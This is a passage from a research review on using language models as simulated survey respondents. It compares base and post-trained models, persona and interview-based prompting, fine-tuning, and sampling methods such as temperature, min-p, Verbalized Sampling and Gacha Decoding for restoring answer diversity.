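|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
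| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were much better at playing individual respondents. The post-trained models' responses overlapped 8 to 14 times as much in their two-word sequences, even at a temperature of 1.5. Post-trained models also doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. Post-trained models can therefore understate disagreement within groups and exaggerate it between them.

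The base models did better than the post-trained ones, but on this measure they beat an equal split in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They did better on a measure that gives partial credit for choosing a neighbouring option. Some of the gap between the two kinds of model may come from the prompts, because base models need an interview transcript and post-trained models need an instruction. But the gap is large and appears in all three pairs, which helps explain why early results with GPT-3 looked better than later ones with chatbots.

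The post-trained models seem to contain more information about the range of opinion than their individual answers show. When asked to estimate the percentages directly, two of the three were more accurate than their base models, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error of all, at 0.142. Someone who needs only the percentages may not need simulated respondents.

### Options that nobody chooses

Questions that let respondents choose several answers make missing opinions easy to spot. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) gave models the characteristics of 500 people and asked the models to select every option that applied. The main results cover two US questions, about media use and recent life events, and a German one about the most important political issues.

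Simulated respondents never chose 66 of the 128 answer options available across all models and questions. With two of five models, no simulated respondent reported visiting an emergency room, although 22.1% of real respondents had. With two of three models, no simulated German respondent named immigration as a major issue, compared with 23% of real Germans.

The 500 descriptions used only four characteristics, and many were identical. The smallest set had 57 distinct descriptions. But if 22.1% of a population has been to an emergency room, the chance that a random sample of even 57 people includes none of them is less than one in a million.

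When Doudkin asked each simulated person for the probability of every option, no option ended up at zero, which is almost guaranteed because any positive probability counts. More usefully, this reduced the average error on the two US questions by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points. The German question let respondents choose at most two options, but two of the three models gave probabilities that added up to far more than two, and their error rose until Doudkin scaled the probabilities down.

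Doudkin also asked the models directly, without personas, what percentage of the population would choose each option. Averaged over up to 20 repetitions, their answers had an average error of 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the panels that selected options. The direct question had the lower error in all nine comparisons. Matching the published percentages is therefore not evidence that a model can simulate individuals.

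Published results may also be in the training data. For three narrow demographic groups whose results nobody had published, neither the panels nor the direct question did better than repeating the national percentages. Three groups is a small sample, but the result suggests that success on national figures may not extend to subgroups. Doudkin has a commercial interest in synthetic panels, and these conclusions run against it.

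### Do whole respondents resemble real people?

Simulated respondents can match the human percentages on every question and still combine answers in ways that real people don't, as in the example with two policies. The GPT-5.4 study found signs of this. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of answers was related in the simulated data and in the human data, then compared the two patterns. The correlation between them was 0.28 to 0.42 for immigration and 0.57 to 0.69 for ethics. For a random resample of the human data, it was almost exactly 1.

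Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compare whole respondents. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as one point, and measure the distance between two people as their average difference per question. For each human respondent, they find the closest simulated respondent. They then take the distance that 95% of the human respondents fall within and divide it by the same figure for the closest other human:

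respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(human to nearest simulated) / d₉₅(human to nearest other human)

If 95% of people are within a distance of 0.36 of a simulated respondent and within 0.30 of another person, the gap is 0.36/0.30, or 1.2. A gap of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would. The 95% cutoff focuses the gap on people with unusual combinations of views, who are the easiest to miss, while ignoring the most extreme cases.

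The researchers tested six language models on US data from the World Values Survey and ANES, with 100 simulated and 100 real respondents in each demographic group. They also built three statistical baselines from the human data. The first draws each answer independently, so it reproduces the percentage of people giving each answer but none of the links between questions. The second, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the links between pairs of questions. The third, a latent class model, divides people into two types and draws each answer independently within a type.

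| Source of respondents | Gap, World Values Survey | Gap, ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six language models, percentages corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer independently at random from the correct percentages. That comparison favours the baselines, because they were fitted to the people they had to match and the models were not. In the fairer comparison in the last row, the researchers corrected the models' percentages on each question, and all six models then beat independent answers. The models' answers evidently reflect something about which opinions go together, but the errors in their percentages outweigh it.

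The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly simulated typical respondents and left unusual real respondents without a close match. On ANES, the other three models also produced combinations of answers unlike any real respondent's. More variation would help the first group, but in the second it might just add more implausible respondents.

Other settings narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Showing the model all of a respondent's earlier answers, instead of up to three, narrowed the gap in every case. Some larger models and longer reasoning brought the gap slightly below the score for independent answers on ANES, but no setting did better than the copula. Varying the temperature between 0.1 and 1.5 changed the gap by at most 0.033.

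Adding simulated respondents narrows the gap only slowly. When Kumagae and Kaneko increased the number per group from 100 to 10,000, the gap for three open-weight models fell to between 1.09 and 1.13. If that trend continued, reaching 1 would take 500,000 to 700,000 simulated respondents to cover 100 people. The true number is probably higher, because the gains were already slowing.

### What too little spread does to a study

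Researchers often use a pilot study to decide how many people they need, and Argyle and colleagues suggested using silicon samples for early work of this kind. But the calculation depends directly on spread. The standardised effect size, d, is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

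n ≈ 15.7 / d²

If a simulation gets the difference between groups right but understates the standard deviation, the standardized effect looks larger than it is, and a study planned from the simulation will have too small a sample.

| Share of the human standard deviation kept | Apparent effect | Planned sample per group | Real chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 393 | 80% |
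| 70% | 0.29 | 193 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 99 | 29% |
| 24% | 0.83 | 23 | 10% |

With the average loss in the GPT-5.4 study, a researcher would recruit about one-seventeenth of the people needed. Any significant difference the study found would also be misleading, because with 23 people per group the observed difference must be nearly three times the true one to reach significance. If a simulation instead keeps 24% of the *variance*, it keeps about 49% of the standard deviation, so the effect looks like 0.41 and the planned sample is about a quarter of what the study needs. The required sample size can't be calculated for questions where every simulated person gives the same answer.

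In one real example, simulated respondents varied too little and also exaggerated a difference. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a survey would need to detect a change since 2012 in how much more warmly partisans feel towards their own side than towards the other. A 99% chance of detecting it would take 33 people according to the ChatGPT data, but about 300 according to the human data. The simulated standard deviation was about half the real one (16.1 points instead of 31.4), which alone makes the sample almost four times too small. The simulated change was also too large (12.5 points instead of 7.8), which accounts for the rest of the shortfall.

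Low spread also makes a simulated survey look too precise. The margin of error for an average is proportional to the standard deviation, so 1,000 simulated people with 24% of the human standard deviation seem to give an average as precise as one from about 17,000 real people, even though that average may be wrong.

### How pollsters have responded

By mid-2025, some startups offering AI replacements for human respondents had reached high valuations, according to the US survey firm Verasight, which began testing the idea itself. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff put questions from other pollsters and market researchers to 2,000 US adults and a matched synthetic sample. The synthetic answers did not reproduce human patterns on either political or non-political subjects.

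*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes THESEUS, the firm's most ambitious attempt. THESEUS started with 1,000 people from US census data and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate their politics. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to give each answer. Across 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 percentage points.

The error was smallest for voting intention in congressional elections (1.8 points) and approval of President Trump (2.1 points), close to that of a real poll of 1,000 people. It was largest (12.8 points) for a question about how much people had heard of the US military strike in Venezuela. The model does best on questions such as presidential approval, where new surveys are least needed because pollsters already ask them constantly.

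Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because the remaining error came from the model and not from chance. Giving the model current news made most answers worse. The simulated respondents' opinions followed the news summary and converged.

Errors were larger within parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. THESEUS made both groups too moderate, whereas ChatGPT had made partisans too extreme. One possible reason is that THESEUS used probabilities instead of single answers. It also estimated each person's party, ideology and past vote with separate models, which may have given some people a contradictory mix of the three.

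Morris and colleagues conclude that synthetic samples are predictions of opinion, not measurements of it. Verasight has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells surveys of real people, but its results agree with those of the academic studies. Gallup announced in 2026 that it was researching whether simulated respondents could work for its business, and several competitors have started similar research or launched products.

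## Can describing a person to the model restore the missing variation?

Describing a person helps, but a short demographic description mostly changes each group's average answer and leaves the simulated people within each group too alike. Interviews and earlier survey answers restore more of the variation, but someone has to collect them from real people first.

### Variation between groups and within them

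Persona prompting, which gives the model a different person to play each time, is the natural remedy for uniform answers. Most of the simulated surveys described so far already used it. In the GPT-5.4 study, each persona had 14 characteristics, but the answers still showed only about a quarter of the human spread.

A standard identity in statistics helps to explain why:

total variance = variance of the group averages + average variance within groups

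Suppose a population has two equally sized groups, and 60% of one and 40% of the other agree with a statement. Counting agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0, the total variance is 0.25. The difference between the group averages contributes 0.01, and disagreement within the groups contributes 0.24. A description that names the group can shift the model's answers toward that group's average. The remaining 96% of the variance has to come from different answers to the same description, which post-trained models rarely give.

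Listing more characteristics divides people into smaller groups, but demographics often predict opinions poorly. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to a Taiwanese election survey using five demographic variables. The model predicted 47.0% of people's answers correctly, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer.

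### Flattened identity groups

The best-known study of this problem is Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people to cover 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability, and had four models from 2023 answer the same open-ended questions while playing members of those groups. With 100 responses per group and question, the models' responses were less varied than people's for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. On a five-point scale, responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three points. For example, simulated non-binary people kept describing how hard it was to have their pronouns ignored, while real participants described a range of pronouns and experiences.

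Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. That explanation is incomplete, because base models are trained this way too and still simulate more varied respondents than post-trained models do. Post-training probably causes much of the flattening.

Personas can also add the wrong kind of variation. In one study, people outside some groups wrote as if they belonged to them, and the models' responses often resembled these imitations more than what members wrote about themselves. For example, when GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision, it answered a question about immigration by mentioning that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. Models probably respond this way because online text that names an identity is often written about the group rather than by its members. Such responses make groups look more different without representing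 them more accurately.

Replacing labels such as "Black woman" in the prompt with names typical of the group often made responses more like those of real members, but this worked less well for white personas. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 increased one measure of variety in wording to the human level, but only because the text had become incoherent.

A researcher who wants a wide range of reactions but doesn't need to represent a population may not need demographic labels. In three of the four models, random personas with details such as pets and favourite meals produced the widest range of reactions.

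### Can the model adopt the view it is given?

Persona prompting depends on steerability, which is how faithfully a model adopts the perspective its prompt specifies. Dierking and colleagues tested how one-sided training affects steerability. They used questions that each describe an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, one for each pole of a cultural-value dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each pole.

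The models then answered new questions in three tests. The default test specified no perspective. In the steering test, the model was told to answer according to one pole and, separately, the other, and a question counted as a success only if the model followed both instructions. In the recognition test, the model had to identify which answer matched a described pole, and it had to be right for both poles. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning.

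| Test | Before training | After one-sided training | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both poles when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

When a model failed to answer from an opposing view (steering), it usually also failed to identify which answer that view called for (recognition). On a minority of questions, it identified the answer but didn't give it, as would be expected if it were refusing. Training on recognition questions alone restored both abilities and mostly kept the trained default, so a model can have a strong default and still be able to adopt other views.

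It is less certain that the model had lost its understanding of the opposing view. Independent guesses would pass the recognition test 25% of the time, so a score of 11% suggests that the model was often picking the trained answer whatever the question asked. Free-text answers support this reading. A judge model rated them from 1 to 7, where 7 means full agreement with the requested view and 4 is neutral. When the model was told to take the opposing view, its average rating fell only from 6.28 to 5.12, so it still usually argued for that side. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because the recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly, so practice with one may carry over to the other.

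One-sided training is a test condition, whereas developers of deployed models combine many objectives and values. The loss of steerability also depends on how far training lets the model move from its starting point. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, steerability stayed above 80% with a KL weight of 2 but fell below 25% with a weight of 0.05.

Their smaller experiment, which is closer to silicon sampling, used political questions from Pew surveys on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree. Even before the one-sided training, Llama 3.1 followed both groups' positions on only 46% of the questions. Training towards one group lowered this to 31%, and recognition training raised it to 66%. Persona prompts may therefore fail on real opinion questions even without deliberately one-sided training.

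### Profiles built from long interviews

A richer description can distinguish between people with the same demographics. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants also completed surveys, personality tests, economic games and experiments, most of which they repeated two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 plays each person.

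The table shows how often the simulated answer matched the real one on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. The researchers withheld the test questions from the material the model received and dropped 27 questions from the test because these closely resembled interview questions.

| Source of the answer | Matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% |
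| Model with a short self-written description | 59.7% |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics were barely more useful for predicting a person's answers than knowing the most common answer. Simulations based on demographics matched a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time, but matched the actual person only 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the no-information simulation less often (64%) and the actual person more often (73%).

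High individual accuracy doesn't guarantee realistic spread. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which matches simulated people with their real counterparts in 19 studies, calculates accuracy by dividing the average error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from one. If half of a sample answers 2 and half answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, a simulation that always answers 3 has an accuracy of 0.75 but no spread. Researchers therefore need to measure spread separately, as Park and colleagues also did.

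| Measure | Demographics | Interview and surveys | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The 70% figure for demographics partly reflects exaggerated differences between liberals and conservatives. If the average correlation with ideology, r, is typical, the spread among people of the same ideology is roughly the overall standard deviation times √(1 − r²). By that estimate, demographics preserve about 60% of the human spread within an ideology, while interviews and surveys preserve about 83%. The 70% may also depend on the model, since the older GPT-4o showed little loss of spread with demographics alone.

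Interviews improve the match with individuals, the spread of answers and the relationships between answers, but they are expensive. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. Shorter interviews might be enough, because accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript. The extra information did not improve predictions in economic games played for real money, where no version of the simulation beat guessing the average choice.

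Several of the researchers founded or hold shares in companies that sell simulations of people. But they report the remaining distortions in detail and say their results do not show that simulated answers can replace human ones.

### Other survey answers as context

Existing surveys are a cheaper source of detail. Ku and colleagues gave three open-weight models a respondent's demographics and 28 answers from the Taiwanese survey, then asked them to predict that respondent's answers to 14 other questions. They call this cross-survey transfer, although both sets of questions come from one survey.

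The best language model matched 52.1% of answers. A random forest, a standard statistical method, matched 58.3% after training on the answers of about 960 other people. Ku and colleagues point out that the language model achieved about 90% of the random forest's accuracy without such training. But always guessing the most common answer matches 46.6%, and the language model improved on this by less than half as much as the random forest did.

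The three models kept 67–85% of the human standard deviation, compared with 72% for the random forest. The random forest lost variation too. Any method that gives each person the single most likely answer tends to miss unusual ones. The prompts also told the language models how the whole population had answered each question, so these figures don't show how much variation the 28 answers would restore by themselves.

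The researchers also tested whether safety training caused the loss of variation. They made a second version of each model by removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests.

| Model | Matches, original | Matches, refusal removed | Spread kept, original | Spread kept, refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 45.2% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 52.0% | 84% | 76% |
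| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 45.4% | 67% | 45% |

Removing refusals increased the spread of answers in only one model, which also became much less accurate. Refusal behaviour is therefore probably not the main reason for the narrow answers, but other effects of post-training could still be, since this change leaves them in place.

Giving the model a person's earlier answers mainly improves the match with individuals, and it helps most on opinions closely tied to party. The language models matched 67% of answers about which party would best improve welfare, but only 23% of positions on an 11-point scale from Taiwanese independence to unification with China. The random forest matched 56% of those positions, so answers from other Taiwanese people contained information that the language models lacked or couldn't use.

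### Fine-tuning on survey data

Fine-tuning lets a model learn from other people's answers to the questions it will have to predict. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B in this way and tested it on people outside the training data. Its accuracy when given interviews and surveys rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the highest in the study. Across eight measures of distortion, including spread and relationships between answers, the fine-tuned model closed a median of 69% of the gap between the demographic simulations and real people, compared with 53.5% for the Claude simulations given the same information.

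The fine-tuned model still needed detailed information about each person. With demographics alone, it reached only 62.2% accuracy and closed 28% of the gap. In the economic games, both fine-tuned versions gave nearly everyone the same answer, so training on human data does not by itself prevent mode collapse.

This remedy improves accuracy, spread and the links between answers, but it needs the most human data: profiles of the people to simulate and other people's answers to the target questions. A researcher who has collected all this has already done much of the survey. Simpler methods are also competitive. Decision trees using demographics and other survey answers reached 72.6%. Kumagae and Kaneko did not include fine-tuned models in their test of whole respondents, so it is unclear whether those models would pass.

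### Asking for a distribution

A researcher can also ask the model for the percentage of people who would choose each answer, or for the probability that a particular person would choose it. Doudkin and Grief-Albert et al. both found that these estimates usually match population percentages better than single answers collected from post-trained models. This method needs no new human data except to check the result.

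Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model normally plays one character, a helpful assistant, and that a simulated person is that assistant imitating someone else. An assistant can estimate public opinion well without being able to imitate many different people. They also say post-training may simply make outputs less random, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

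Asking the model for percentages produces no individual respondents, so researchers can't see which opinions go together. Drawing each answer at random from a simulated person's probabilities would add variation, but it would not recover links between opinions that the person's description leaves out.

Percentages for subgroups may also need correction. In an exploratory analysis of 30 demographic groups, Doudkin had two models estimate the probability of each answer. Their average errors were 6.1 and 5.1 percentage points. Assuming that every group matched the national figures gave a smaller error of 4.9 points. The models captured much of how groups differed from one another, but their overall estimates for each answer were too high or too low. Correcting these estimates with human results from ten groups reduced the errors for the remaining groups to 4.4 and 2.8 points. Doudkin devised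 the correction after an earlier failure and did not compare it with the methods survey statisticians usually use for small groups.

### Which survey tasks does the evidence support?

The easiest use of simulated respondents to defend is piloting a questionnaire. They might reveal an ambiguous question or a missing answer option, and a mistake at this stage does little harm because real people still answer the final version. Wang and colleagues and Ku and colleagues both consider piloting a reasonable use, but neither study tested whether simulated respondents find the problems that real ones would.

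Researchers often use pilots to choose a sample size, but simulated responses are less reliable for this. Even with interviews and surveys, the simulations by Park and colleagues made effects look 4.9 times too large in the median experiment. A sample planned from that estimate would be about 24 times (4.9²) too small.

For a rough estimate of national opinion on a familiar question, asking the model directly for percentages takes less compute than simulating respondents and is usually more accurate. Estimates for subgroups need correction with human data, as do estimates on new subjects, where the model has no published results to draw on.

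Detailed profiles are most useful when a researcher expects to ask the same people many further questions about related attitudes. The researcher can then spread the cost of the interviews over many predictions and check some of them by asking the participants again. The evidence does not support using simulations to measure how divided a population is or how its opinions relate to one another, because even with the best profiles, the simulated answers were too uniform and too closely tied to ideology.

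## Can prompting or decoding restore diversity?

Changing the prompt can restore much of the variety that post-training removes, but raising the temperature restores little before the text becomes incoherent. The strongest results come from having a model list possible answers and then using a random number generator to select among them. None of these methods guarantees that answers will appear in realistic proportions, and several reduce quality or require many extra calls to the model.

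### Raising the temperature

Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time and an equally good one 1% of the time. A temperature of 2 replaces the odds of 99 to 1 with their square root, about 10 to 1, so the split becomes 91/9. Getting to 75/25 takes a temperature above 4.

Temperature also applies to every other token in the response. Where only one token makes sense, the model might give it a probability of 99.9% and spread the remaining 0.1% evenly over 1,000 wrong ones. The combined probability of the wrong tokens rises to 9% at a temperature of 1.5 and to 50% at 2. Errors gain more probability than rare answers do because there are so many possible errors.

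Post-trained models often favor one answer by more than 99 to 1. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose between options with given probabilities, such as 70/30. For some requests, its most likely answer was more than a million times as probable as the second most likely. At a temperature of 2, the API's maximum, that ratio is still about 1,100 to 1. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

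Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, tested higher temperatures on GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They computed the Vendi Score only over answers that reached 95% of the model's usual quality on the same prompt. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the score from 2.6 to 3.1 on chat requests but left it at 6.3 for stories. In a test with fewer samples, sampling from the ten most likely tokens at a temperature of 3 lowered the story score from 5.3 to 3.1. When they sampled from the 20 most likely tokens at a temperature of 5, almost no stories met the quality threshold.

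With Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, users can't change the temperature at all when the models reason before answering.

### Top-p and min-p

Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens, so it can't add variety by itself, only make a higher temperature safer. The same is true of min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 9% when the top token has a probability of 90%, and 0.5% when it has a probability of 5%. The filter is therefore stricter when the model is confident than when many continuations are plausible.

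*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reported that min-p beats top-p on both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed the evidence and found no such advantage. The original human study had left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, which made up a third of the total. In the high-diversity setting, min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons, but in only one after correction for the number of tests. Nguyen's team then ran a new study, in which min-p led only at settings that gave worse results than other available settings. Schaeffer's team also compared the samplers on school arithmetic, with equal tuning for each. Min-p did no better than the others for most models, though that test doesn't measure diversity, only accuracy.

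*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such filters struggle. Each filter ranks tokens by probability and discards those below a cutoff. The researchers had a judge model check which tokens could lead to a valid response, and found many valid ones far down the ranking, mixed with invalid ones, so a cutoff strict enough to exclude the invalid tokens also discards valid ones. These losses compound over successive tokens. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten choices, only 11% of the valid responses remain reachable.

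To estimate how much variety is lost this way, they built a filter that used the judge's labels for the first two tokens of each response. Its embedding diversity was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens), 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for both top-p and no filter. The scores varied widely around these averages, so the ranking is only suggestive. The argument also covers only sampling from a fixed prompt, because a new prompt gives the model a different distribution.

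### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute much of the collapse to typicality bias, propose changing the prompt. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, replaces "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. Software can then use all five or pick one at random, optionally weighted by the stated probabilities.

Their argument starts from a model so collapsed that it always gives the most likely response. Suppose that before post-training it told joke A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. A request for one joke now always gets A. A request for a list also has a single most likely response, but that response contains several jokes. A request for a distribution gets the most likely description of the distribution, ideally "A 40%, B 35%, C 25%". Repeatedly drawing jokes with those weights would restore the original mix, even though the model writes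 the same text every time.

This is a convincing reason to expect that asking for several answers will help, with or without probabilities. The extra benefit of asking for probabilities depends on the model accurately describing its original distribution, and post-training could distort that description too.

The table shows average results for creative writing, with 30 samples per prompt. Diversity is mean pairwise embedding distance, as a percentage.

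| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A new answer each turn, with earlier ones visible | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized Sampling after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

*Verbalized Sampling* is best known for the claim that its basic method, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, increases diversity 1.6 to 2.1 times compared with asking for one answer at a time. Compared with asking for a list without probabilities, the gain is only 6% to 20%. Listing alone provided 59% to 89% of the improvement over single requests. Human raters saw a similar pattern in jokes, rating their variety on a scale from 1 to 4 at 1.83 with single requests, 2.93 with lists and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. Adding probabilities made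 more difference for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 respectively.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller models GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Plain lists and basic Verbalized Sampling both lowered quality, but less in the larger models. Versions of Verbalized Sampling that used step-by-step reasoning or several turns raised quality in the larger models. A user can also ask only for answers with a probability below a threshold, and lower thresholds gave more varied answers.

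In a dialogue test, models played people deciding whether to donate to a children's charity while GPT-4.1 tried to persuade them. Verbalized Sampling brought the simulated donations closer to real ones. With this method, GPT-4.1 matched a small Llama model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on human dialogues, and DeepSeek-R1 came closer than the Llama model to the real median donation. The simulated people still used more complex language than real people.

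To test synthetic data, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each type of prompt, then fine-tuned three small Qwen models on each set. The models' average accuracy was 32.8% without the new problems. It fell to 30.7% with problems written one at a time, but rose to 34.5% with lists and 37.3% with Verbalized Sampling. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the problems, accuracy was 34.1% with lists and 34.9% with Verbalized Sampling, so asking for probabilities made little difference.

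Later tests also suggest that Verbalized Sampling increases diversity mainly by asking for a list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, it performs about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers to simple questions, coverage was 92.8% for the plain request and 87.2% when the same request also asked for probabilities. With Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

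### Are the stated probabilities calibrated?

Stated probabilities are calibrated if answers given a probability of 20% occur 20% of the time. The results are mixed where there is a known distribution to check these probabilities against.

More varied answers aren't necessarily realistic. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a travel destination produced two different airports, while one request for a distribution produced about 35. But the paper scores the single answers by their distance from the stated distribution, so this comparison can't show whether the probabilities assigned to the 35 airports are realistic.

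Jang and colleagues found a similar contrast in GPT-4o, which gave the same answer in all 200 calls when it was supposed to produce a 70/30 split, yet described the split correctly. The description was easy because the prompt contained the numbers. On survey questions, which are a harder test, a model's stated distribution had less than half the error of answers from simulated respondents.

In behavioural research, too, stated distributions generally match human responses better than sampled answers do. *CogGym* (2026) compares Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers with people's in experiments on human cognition. For text experiments, the median divergence from human responses was 0.29 with ten sampled answers and 0.11 with stated distributions, though even a perfect simulation would have shown some divergence with only ten samples. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also finds stated distributions more accurate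 in general, but not for models trained specifically on human behaviour. One such model, Centaur-70B, ranked second when researchers sampled its answers and last when it stated a distribution.

The probabilities a model states can be poorly calibrated even when they are closer to the real proportions than repeated sampling is. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that a model's confidences in several candidate answers often add up to more than one and remain too high. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model naming US states gives Alaska 17%, although an equal share would be 2% and Alaska has about 0.2% of the population. In the donation dialogues, one of the two best settings ignored the stated probabilities and picked a candidate at random, so asking for probabilities may mainly prompt the model to include less typical answers. Anyone who needs accurate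 proportions would need to check them against real data.

### Lists, personas and dice

Geng and colleagues compared several methods on Claude Opus 4.8, with 256 answers to each request. The scores again count only answers of sufficient quality.

| Method | Vendi Score, chat | Vendi Score, stories | Stories good enough to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1.8 | 5.5 | 80% |
| Random string in the prompt | 2.9 | 6.1 | 97% |
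| Verbalized Sampling | 4.1 | 6.9 | 47% |
| Random persona in the prompt | 5.5 | 8.4 | 84% |
| Plain list | 7.9 | 5.7 | 19% |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.1 | 11.8 | 98% |

For chat, a plain list did almost twice as well as Verbalized Sampling. The researchers suggest that lists did better here than in earlier work because they tuned the length of the lists and drew many more answers. Lists are a poor choice for stories, since four out of five stories produced this way fell below the quality threshold. Verbalized Sampling also hurt the quality of Opus's stories, but it hurt GPT-5.5's much less, with 74% passing compared with 83% for single requests.

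Gacha Decoding, the researchers' own method, has the model write only one finished story per response. The model first names the decisions that shape a story, such as its setting and narrator. It lists at least 32 options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. For the next decision, the model lists options that fit this choice. After four decisions, a final draw picks one of eight complete plans, and the model writes the story. If each list has exactly 32 options, there are more than eight million possible routes (32⁴ × 8).

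The external random numbers are essential. When Opus chose from its own lists, it favoured options near the middle, and the chat score fell from 10.6 to 5.3. When GPT-OSS always picked its most likely token, so that only the external draws were random, Gacha's chat score fell by 5%, while the score for plain lists fell by 38% because the model tends to write the same list again without randomness.

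Gacha also found kinds of answer that other methods missed. Among 256 horror stories that Opus wrote about a Singapore apartment, only Gacha produced any in the second person. The story comparison may overstate Gacha's advantage, because every method's prompt named the attributes that the diversity score would measure, and Gacha can turn such attributes directly into decisions. On chat requests, 20% of Gacha's answers failed the quality check, compared with 5% of single answers.

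### Randomness from strings and rewording

A string written by the model can supply the randomness without any lists. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), Misaki and Akiba have the model write a random string and then convert it into a choice by a fixed rule. The string doesn't need to be perfectly random. Suppose each of ten characters is even 80% of the time and odd 20% of the time, independently of the others. The number of odd characters is then even 50.3% of the time, almost the same as a fair coin flip. The method fails if the model always writes the same string.

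Misaki and Akiba report that when a model writes a random string and uses it to choose between options, its choices come out in nearly ideal proportions, especially with highly capable models and longer reasoning. Jang and colleagues had no success when GPT-4o followed a sampling procedure step by step, because the random number it started from was biased. When they asked it for a random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. A string may work better than a single number because the model makes many small random choices instead of one large one. But a string is easier to convert into a choice between two options than into a poem, and when Geng and colleagues supplied random strings from outside the model, they added little variety to chat.

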